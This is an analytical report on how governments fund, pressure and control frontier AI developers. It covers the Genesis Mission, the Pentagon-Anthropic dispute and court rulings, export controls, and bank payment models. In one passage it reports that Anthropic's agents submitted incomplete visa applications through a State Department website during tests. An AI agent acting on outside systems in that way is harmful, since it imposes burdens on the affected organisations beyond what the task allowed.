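The Department of Energy is better equipped than the Pentagon to train AI. Its national laboratories employ thousands of scientists and run supercomputers that the United States built largely for nuclear weapons work and physics. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order requires the department to connect those machines with federal scientific data and laboratory instruments, and to use the resulting platform to train "scientific foundation models", which are broad models of a field such as chemistry, and create agents that test hypotheses.

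Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends on research each year. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI were among the first to sign up, and the mission's consortium now has about 70 members.

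The department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In October it gave $159 million to 12 of the larger ones. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes a simulated fusion device, an assistant for tuning a particle accelerator, and a much larger database of RNA structures for training biology models. The average award is about $13 million, a hundredth of the cost of renting 300,000 chips for one 90-day run.

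None of these projects aims to build a general model that could write, program and hack. The biology projects still need watching, because even a narrow model that designs proteins could help someone make a weapon.

The laboratories could train larger models. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has about 38,000 AMD chips, each with a peak of roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running it for 90 days at 35 per cent of peak, the same assumptions as for the trading firms, would yield about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimated training compute of GPT-4. In October 2025 the department also announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, Solstice would reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly the training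 compute of Grok 4.

Such a run would occupy the whole machine for three months. Scientists compete for time on these computers, so a director who gave all of it to one chatbot would have to defend the choice to climate modellers, physicists and weapons designers.

The laboratories mostly use models from outside. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer. AlphaEvolve writes many variations of a program, the researchers measure which run fastest and still give correct answers, and the system builds on the best. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oak Ridge computer scientist Oscar Hernandez says that work that might have taken months took days.

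Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft budget would provide at most $467.8 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding".

### National models elsewhere

Other governments have paid for general language models trained from scratch. The table's compute figures come from the training formula and the developers' own numbers. The last column compares each model with the largest training run known when it came out.

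| Model | State's part | Parameters | Training FLOP | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE, September 2023) | A government institute trained it | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 6 times larger |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, September 2025) | Public universities trained it on a national supercomputer | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 80 times larger |
| Sarvam 105B (India, February 2026) | The state subsidised the chips | 105 billion, about 10 billion active | About 7 × 10²³ | About 700 times larger |

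The gap in compute has grown mainly because companies kept multiplying theirs while states did not. It overstates the difference in ability, because newer methods get more out of each operation and Sarvam uses the same mixture-of-experts design as DeepSeek.

Among government-built models, Falcon came closest to the frontier. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The institute's later Falcon models have been smaller. Another Emirati project, K2 Think, started from an open model by Alibaba.

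Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published its weights, training data and method, which leading companies don't do. They left out material whose owners had opted out, and about 40 per cent of the data is in languages other than English. They rate the model roughly level with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. It is a good tool for researchers and perhaps for public offices, but it is unlikely to find flaws in a hardened browser.

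India chose a start-up, Sarvam, and gave it subsidised access to 4,096 H100 chips for about six months. Running continuously at 35 per cent of peak, the chips could have produced about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for training GPT-4. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model used about a thirtieth of that. Some of the rest went to other models and experiments.

Chinese state laboratories were early to build large models. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, though the tenfold gap means little because the two designs differ. Private companies have since overtaken the state laboratories. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory built its scientific model Intern-S1, released in 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen3. The Chinese state now has more of a presence near the frontier as an investor, through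 its voting stake in DeepSeek, than as a developer.

Aramco's Metabrain is still the state-linked model with the most compute among these. An oil company can buy chips and hire engineers much as a technology company does.

### Why states trail companies

Pay is the most obvious reason. The main US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even a tenth of that would be far more than a civil service could match. Governments also struggle to fill ordinary posts. In February 2026, only three of the ten positions on the Pentagon's responsible AI team were filled, and officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they were unlikely to hire during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep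 pace with department's ambitions* (2026) describes the audit. Those are oversight jobs, so the vacancies are weak evidence about hiring engineers, but the same office would have to recruit both.

Procurement is slow even when the product already exists. The Pentagon announced its partnership with OpenAI for GenAI.mil in February 2026, and ChatGPT Mil went live at the end of August. Before launch, a model has to pass security tests involving the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's network agency. Those checks are sensible for a system that will handle military data, but a training team has to decide within days whether to restart a failing run or order more chips, and can't wait for such an approval process.

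Few states own enough chips. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used to train the Apertus language model, has about 10,750 Nvidia AI chips, fewer than half as many as the trading firm XTX. Start-ups, universities and government bodies share India's subsidised pool, which had about 38,000 chips in 2025.

The main reason the United States doesn't build its own frontier models is probably that it doesn't need to. Washington could fund a frontier training run with a tiny fraction of its defence budget and hire contractors to get around the government pay scale. But companies already sell it the best models, so a state-built one would arrive late and probably be worse. That reason would weaken if every leading developer refused the government's terms, and it has never applied as strongly to countries that need a foreign government's permission to use the best models.

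### Should middle powers build their own?

The question became urgent for allies in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that middle powers, meaning wealthy or influential countries other than the United States and China, might need their own frontier model. He writes that Washington acted over domestic cybersecurity and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Nobody there had seriously considered that allies would lose access as a side effect. He doubts that trade ties or good relations can restrain a president who acts this way while Congress does nothing. If frontier AI also brings decisive economic and military advantages, a country without its own system is at the mercy of those that have one.

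Leicht thinks no single middle power could manage it. Middle powers' capital markets are too shallow for private investors to cover the cost, no government could fund it alone, and a lone country could not withstand American pressure over trade or security. He proposes a core of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The members would commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, because Washington would have a strong incentive to lure them away one at a time.

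He is a sceptic himself, and invites readers who disagree to take the essay as proof that the idea is hopeless. Europe has the industry and the tax base but lacks a frontier developer and the compute to train a model. Companies close to the frontier are struggling too, and xAI has been renting its chips to Anthropic. A public project would also have to keep the support of voters who might prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

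Most middle powers can't afford to build frontier AI alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion. That is around 2.5 per cent of Canada's annual output, but only about 0.25 per cent of the European Union's. The EU has set aside €20 billion for its planned AI "gigafactories", less than half the cost of a one-gigawatt site. It could fund the rest, but it would have to keep finding more money as frontier training runs grew.

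A cheaper option is for a government to tune and host an open model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which no foreign government could then switch off. By CAISI's estimate, the government would be about eight months behind the frontier, and it would depend on Chinese or American companies continuing to publish their weights. That lag hardly matters for drafting letters or processing tax returns, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against an attacker with a model like Mythos.

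## How can a state take control of a model that a company built?

A government that runs a company's model on its own servers still depends on the company for the next version, and usually for permission to use the current one as it likes. It can reduce that dependence by putting pressure on the company. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the United States tried or threatened most of the available forms of pressure, several of them against one developer, Anthropic.

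The methods give a state different powers. Sight lets officials examine the model, and use lets them run it for their own purposes. A veto lets them stop other people from running it, and command lets them make the company change the model or its terms. The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Main case | What the state gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
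| Coordination | Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | A place to press companies | Legal power of its own |
| Early access | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Sight, and some use, if the developer agrees | A veto |
| Shares | Intel, August 2025 | An asset, and a veto if the shares carry special rights | Use of the product |
| Buying power | Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025–26 | Use on agreed terms, and a way to punish refusal | Command |
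| Export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos, June 2026 | A veto | Use |
| Compulsion | Defense Production Act, threatened in February 2026 | Command, if the courts allow it | A settled legal basis |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord with six technology companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who negotiated with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member. Both men were leading figures on the Pentagon's side of the Anthropic dispute, and they will help write recommendations about AI companies in general.

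The Force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. The charter reportedly raises the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would let officials learn of failures that companies can now keep to themselves.

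Since that meeting, the public has learned about the Force mostly from Clayton's interviews. On 17 October he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems.

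He cited no law that required Anthropic to obey. A company that wants government contracts will often comply anyway, which gives the Force some influence, but a president who creates a body by announcement can dissolve it the same way. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, similarly objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

In November the Justice Department set up its own "Super Intelligence" task force to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters, as Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Its role is therefore to pursue people who steal or misuse models, which adds little to the state's control over the companies that make them.

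### Access before release

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on government access to new models, rests on the president's authority over federal agencies. He can tell officials to offer tests and write a framework, but without a law from Congress he can't oblige a private company to take part, so the 30-day window before release is voluntary.

A classified benchmark determines which models the order covers. Secrecy keeps its test tasks out of training data. When Astra got a perfect score on a hacking test, OpenAI feared that the test's tasks had leaked into the model's training data.

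A secret test also makes it hard for anyone outside government to judge the threshold. A developer can't easily predict whether its next model will cross it, and a rival can't check that officials treated both companies alike. The administration made the problem worse by not publishing its framework by October.

Thirty days is long enough to run a hacking test and find the worst problems. It is probably too short to test how a model behaves over months of work, and agents often fail in long tasks. An intelligence service could also use the model during that time to look for flaws in other people's software. The order gives officials no power to delay the launch if they dislike what they find.

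Governments may not need a legal requirement to get companies to submit their models for testing. The order on voluntary testing came in the same month that the government forced two Anthropic models offline, and a developer that remembered this would think hard before declining a test. China has less need for implied pressure because, since August 2023, its rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public.

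### Shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants already awarded to Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which the administration converted into a share purchase. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages Intel from selling them but does not forbid it.

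A small shareholding can give a state more power over a company than a much larger one. Before approving Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in June 2025, Trump obtained a "golden share", a single share with special rights that let the president block the company from moving its headquarters or shifting production abroad, among other things. Similarly, in 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A golden share in an AI developer could give the state a say over whether to release a model or publish its weights, at almost no cost.

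The reported proposal for the US government to hold 5 per cent of AI companies would cost much more than the Intel purchase. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, its offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Five per cent would have been worth $75 billion, more than eight times the price of the Intel stake. Companies might hand over shares in exchange for permits or contracts, but Anthropic's directors now also answer to public shareholders, who would ask what they were getting in return. The September accord committed companies to monitoring and audits but gave the government no shares.

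Owning 5 per cent of a company's ordinary shares would give a state little control over its models. The state couldn't order engineers to remove a safeguard or demand a private copy of the weights.

Gulf states hold stakes in American developers on similar terms. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a July 2025 memo, which *Wired* published, that large investors could gain soft power because a company hopes they will invest again. He went ahead with Gulf investment because he thought Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. At home, Gulf governments often own the developer outright. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and Arabic models, so the state can appoint the people who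 run it.

India has supported the start-up Sarvam with subsidised chips. This gives the government a different kind of leverage over the company, because it decides who gets the next allocation. That leverage weakens once a company can afford its own chips.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a large customer can and can't get from a company. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025, according to the order, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version named Claude Gov, whose terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous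 warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if officers had broken the terms. It also couldn't change or shut down a model it had already delivered.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any veto over military decisions. Amodei offered to help it move to another supplier if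 it preferred.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's abilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label previously aimed at foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and essential to the military.

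Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon made the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

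More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company told the court that a full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. That estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, but the government didn't rebut it.

### Two lawsuits and four rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces, covers purchases for national-security computer systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law, along with the wider bans, before Judge Rita Lin in California. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

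| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's bans and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | California | Found the bans and the section 3252 designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, by two votes to one |

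Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and that Anthropic didn't fit that description. The government at first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped this when the evidence showed that the company couldn't. By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth had also gone beyond the law when he barred contractors from all dealings with the company.

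Anthropic didn't win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. Anthropic also made a narrower claim that federal agencies had no legal authority to cut it off as they did. Lin ruled for five of the agencies on that claim, including NASA, because the record didn't show that they had made a final decision. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, so the ruling protected Anthropic from a boycott but didn't restore its contract.

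The D.C. Circuit applied a differently worded law, the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The court held that this requires no malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could send the Pentagon an altered update. The judges accepted the lack of prior notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the same court had sided with the Pentagon in April, after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war.

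Both courts could be right about the wording of the two laws, but they disagree directly about motive. Lin concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic had criticised the government in public, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he acted because contract talks had failed. Lin's reading fits the evidence better. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov under the two limits from the start, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". Michael's email of 4 March is also hard to explain if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage the military. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's reading is the timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted only after the company refused the clause.

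Every AI developer trains its models and sends updates, so if the ability to tamper with a product is enough, the government could use the D.C. Circuit's reasoning against OpenAI or Google as easily as against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, raises the same concern about a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying. The statute has other requirements, so a court might not go that far, but the ruling leaves officials a lot of discretion.

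Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November, so the designation under the 2018 act still stood at the start of December 2026. Government contractors could therefore face orders to report or stop their use of Claude on federal work.

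### What the Pentagon got for its pressure

The Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities". He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. He probably described the restrictions too broadly, because the court record shows a narrower dispute over two uses, and Anthropic had already accepted military work as sensitive as offensive hacking.

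The military also found it hard to stop using Anthropic's models. CNBC reported that the military used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. It needed until the autumn to move most classified work to other companies, and could do that because they offered comparable models. If one supplier had been far ahead of the rest, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting its limits and using force.

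Anthropic has also survived, and its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion. This is weak evidence that the state's buying power is harmless, because Lin suspended the broadest ban within a month and investors never saw its full effect. A smaller company that relied more on defence revenue might have given in before any judge ruled.

### Ordering a model offline

In June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models offline temporarily, because of the domestic cybersecurity worries that Leicht describes. By November, Fable 5.2 had succeeded Fable 5.

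The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology leaves the country. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that serves millions of people over the internet can't easily check their citizenship, so a restriction on foreigners can lead it to switch off a model for everyone.

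A company would have some grounds to resist. People who use a model through a website send it questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department has in the past treated remote use of software more leniently than sending the software abroad. But the 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which Lin found Hegseth's designation arbitrary. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but it would have a harder time arguing that officials had made a bad decision.

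Export controls only let a state block a model. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos in April, according to press reports that Lin cites, and they could do so because Anthropic was cooperating. Forcing a model offline doesn't give officials a copy, and it can lose them the goodwill that got them access. Export controls also fail against open models, since American export rules generally don't cover published technology and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

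### Compulsion

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president make companies accept government orders for national defence and fill them first. The legal change he wanted in Anthropic's case was small, because Claude Gov was already running on systems that Anthropic couldn't control. The Pentagon only needed to be released from two sentences in a contract.

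Even that is legally uncertain, because the Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a service the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use were regular terms. The government could reply that Anthropic had changed them for the Pentagon before, and that a company can't use contract terms to escape a wartime law. No court has ruled on the question because the government never placed the order.

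Compelling a company to retrain a model would be even harder. If Claude refused to choose targets, the Pentagon would need Anthropic's engineers to change its behaviour. The engineers could resign, or do the work badly in ways that officials would struggle to detect. To control a frontier model securely, a state therefore has to control skilled people as well as the weights, unless it can hire its own team.

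The most forceful step would be to seize the company. President Harry Truman tried to seize American steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority from Congress. The ruling still limits what a president can do alone, but a future Congress could authorise a takeover of an AI developer, with compensation for its owners. Trump is unlikely to get such a law soon, because Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January 2027.

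Other states face fewer obstacles. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese developer that refused a request could not challenge the government in an independent court the way Anthropic did.

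## What data do governments and banks hold that AI developers lack?

AI developers train general models mostly on publicly available text, such as web pages, books and published code. Governments and banks hold private records of what people earn and spend, which illnesses they have had, and when they crossed a border. A state that gains control over a developer, or a bank that pays for access to a model, can use the model on those records.

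| Records | Holder | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | US Internal Revenue Service | About 160 million individual returns a year |
| Health records | England's National Health Service | Family doctors' files on more than 60 million patients |
| Benefit records | US Social Security Administration | Payments to more than 70 million people |
| Border and immigration biometrics | US Department of Homeland Security | Fingerprints, faces or eye scans of more than 300 million people |
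| Personnel files | US Office of Personnel Management | Tens of millions of people |
| Intercepted communications | US National Security Agency (NSA) | More than 250 million internet communications a year in 2011, under one law |
| Battlefield drone video | OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that works with the army | 2 million hours by late 2024 |
| Card payments | Visa | More than 300 billion a year |
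| Credit files | Equifax, Experian and TransUnion | More than 200 million Americans each |
| Reports of suspected fraud and money laundering | Banks, which send them to the US Treasury | More than 4 million a year |
| Stock and options orders | US exchanges, brokers and regulators | Hundreds of billions of records on a busy day |

The NSA figure comes from a declassified opinion by a judge on the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance, and today's total is probably larger. The Visa figure comes from *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model that Visa trained on its own payment data.

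A developer could buy some of this data. Exchanges sell order-book data to anyone who pays, and credit bureaus sell files to lenders. Developers also have private records, since hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health and money.

### How a model learns from payments

Visa's researchers compare payment models with language models in *TransactionGPT* (2025). A language model predicts the next words from the words before, and a payment model predicts a shopper's next purchases from earlier ones. Training goes roughly like this:

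1. Engineers group the payments by card or customer and sort them by time, so that each person has a history.
2. They turn each payment into tokens. In the model that Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, built for the digital bank Revolut, each field gets a token for its label, such as "Channel", one or more for its value, and a time. Amounts go into buckets, so £8.40 and £8.60 probably share a token. A chatbot would split the digits into fragments and lose track of how large the number is.
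3. The model makes a guess. Visa's TREASURE reads a card's history up to a given payment and predicts sixteen attributes of the next one, including the merchant, the city and the amount. Revolut's PRAGMA instead hides parts of a history, sometimes a whole payment, and fills in the gaps.
4. The training software compares the guess with what happened and adjusts the weights to make the true answer likelier next time.
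5. Engineers reuse the trained model for a particular job. To predict loan defaults, Revolut's team adjusts 2 to 4 per cent of the weights on past loans whose outcome it knows. For fraud, it does the same with payments that turned out to be honest or fraudulent.

For a category such as the merchant, the error in step 4 is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the true answer)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the true merchant a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Visa's network has more than 150 million merchants, too many to score for every payment, so TREASURE scores the true merchant against about a thousand others drawn at random.

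Starling, a British digital bank, is developing a model of this kind on more than 15 billion anonymised transactions, a number Visa handles in under three weeks. According to The Paypers, the bank plans to start using it in early 2027, first to detect fraud and later to give customers budgeting advice. Nvidia is helping to develop the model, and Civo, a British cloud company, runs the computers. Starling's chief information officer, Harriet Rees, co-wrote the government's July 2026 plan for AI in finance, which recommended that firms depend less on a few global suppliers.

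Starling, a UK digital bank, still buys general AI ability from outside. Its spending chatbot uses Google's Gemini to interpret a customer's question, and Starling's own software then does the calculations on the customer's transactions, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK's Digital Bank Starling Introduces AI Banking Tool* (2025). Starling says the data stays inside its own Google Cloud environment and is not used for training.

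### How well payment models work

Starling's model has no results yet, so the evidence comes from companies that started earlier. Yeh and colleagues used about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders, training the TREASURE model on the first 24 months and testing it on the last. It correctly predicted the next merchant 14 per cent of the time and the type of business 43 per cent of the time. It was 111 per cent better than Visa's current system at spotting abnormal behaviour, by Visa's in-house measure.

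The 14 per cent is hard to judge because most people return to the same few shops, and the researchers compared TREASURE with other neural networks, not with the simple guess that a person will go back to a favourite. They also grouped rare merchants under shared labels, so some correct answers may identify a group of merchants rather than a particular shop.

The result on abnormal behaviour is stronger, but much of it comes from the design of the network. With older kinds of network trained on the same data, the improvement over Visa's current system fell to between 40 and 44 per cent. A transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) trained only to spot abnormal payments was already 96 per cent better than Visa's system. Training it to predict everything else as well added about 8 per cent to that.

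TREASURE kept improving with more records, while making the model larger helped less and less. This kind of system seems to be limited more by data than by chips, which gives Visa an advantage over any AI developer. The study used six billion payments, about 2 per cent of what Visa processes in a year.

Revolut trained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including card payments, transfers and taps in its app. Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative improvements, because they consider the absolute scores commercially sensitive. The largest version caught 65 per cent more fraud than Revolut's earlier model, and its alerts were right 17 per cent more often. Even if the largest version caught every case in the test, the earlier model must have missed at least 39 per cent of them.

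In credit scoring, PRAGMA improved by 130 per cent on a measure that rewards a model for finding the few borrowers who default without flagging many others. It improved by 12 per cent on a measure of how often the model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a reliable borrower. A bank would need the absolute scores to know what these gains are worth. PRAGMA was hardly better than the older models at predicting which customers would be profitable. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, calls the gain on subscription payments modest and notes that it barely grew when the model became a hundred times larger.

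Other payment companies report gains. Ant International, based in Singapore, improved its results by 34.5 per cent when it adapted an existing model to a new line of business instead of training one from scratch, according to *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks and FinTechs Are Sitting on the Most Powerful AI Dataset* reports that Stripe's model raised detection of one common type of fraud against large businesses from 59 to 97 per cent. All these companies tested their own systems. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has worked with Revolut, Starling and Mastercard.

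### Does private data make a model more dangerous?

Private records would add little to a model's general ability, which comes mainly from compute and broad text. Revolut's records of account activity came to 207 billion tokens, about a seventieth of DeepSeek-V3's training text, and use a small fixed vocabulary. Intercepted messages are ordinary language, but if the NSA's 250 million communications a year averaged 500 tokens each, they would total less than 1 per cent of V3's training text. Language models also memorise parts of their training data, so the NSA would have to guard a model trained on the messages as closely as the messages.

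Secret technical files could matter much more, because a small number of them might add a dangerous capability. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, and its weapons laboratories keep the results, which developers can't train on. Anthropic had to ask the National Nuclear Security Administration to check whether Claude revealed too much about nuclear weapons, since its own staff couldn't know which facts were sensitive. A government that tuned a model on these files would learn little, as it already has the weapons, but a spy could steal the model or an insider could misuse it.

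Records about people help most with identifying, predicting or targeting particular people. In 2015 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 per cent of them. Somebody who knew where you had lunch on four days could probably find the rest of your spending in such records. An agency that holds tax, benefit and immigration records can link a person's records directly by matching Social Security numbers.

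A system that targets people needs little compute. Revolut's largest model trained on 32 H100 chips for about two weeks, roughly 10,750 chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run would have cost about $21,500, not counting staff, data preparation or failed runs. At 35 per cent of peak speed, it would have used about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, some 700 times below the EU AI Act's threshold. A government model built with the same compute to pick out dissidents would also fall below that threshold.

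The advantage fades if new records stop arriving. Ostroukhov and colleagues used only 25 months of Revolut's history, partly because older events reflect products and habits that no longer exist. Official records also contain mistakes. Many naturalised Americans appear in Social Security files as foreigners because nobody updated their entries, and even a better model trained on those files would learn the error.

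Order-book data gives less of an advantage, since every trading firm can buy the exchanges' feeds. The identity of whoever placed each order is private. A broker that knew a pension fund was halfway through a huge sale could profit by selling before the fund finished, which is why market rules forbid it.

### What AI developers want from banks

Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotech and energy companies to build superhuman AI for those fields, but many of the companies don't trust them with it, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand*, from December 2026, says labs want banks' lending decisions, fraud investigations and risk assessments, which record how experts handled difficult cases. A developer could turn these records into practice problems with known outcomes,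 whereas it would have little use for billions of card payments. The bank that supplied the records might then see its competitors buy the resulting product.

Developers are therefore trying to acquire the expertise without access to the files. Anthropic trains Claude on financial tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for good answers. Nicholas Lin, who runs its financial products, said in May 2026 that this training used no client data. Mint's *Anthropic rolls out new Claude financial agents as OpenAI rivalry escalates* reports that he also said clients tell Anthropic how well Claude does a task and "we bring that back to the model". A bank can still teach Claude a good deal through this feedback while keeping its files private.

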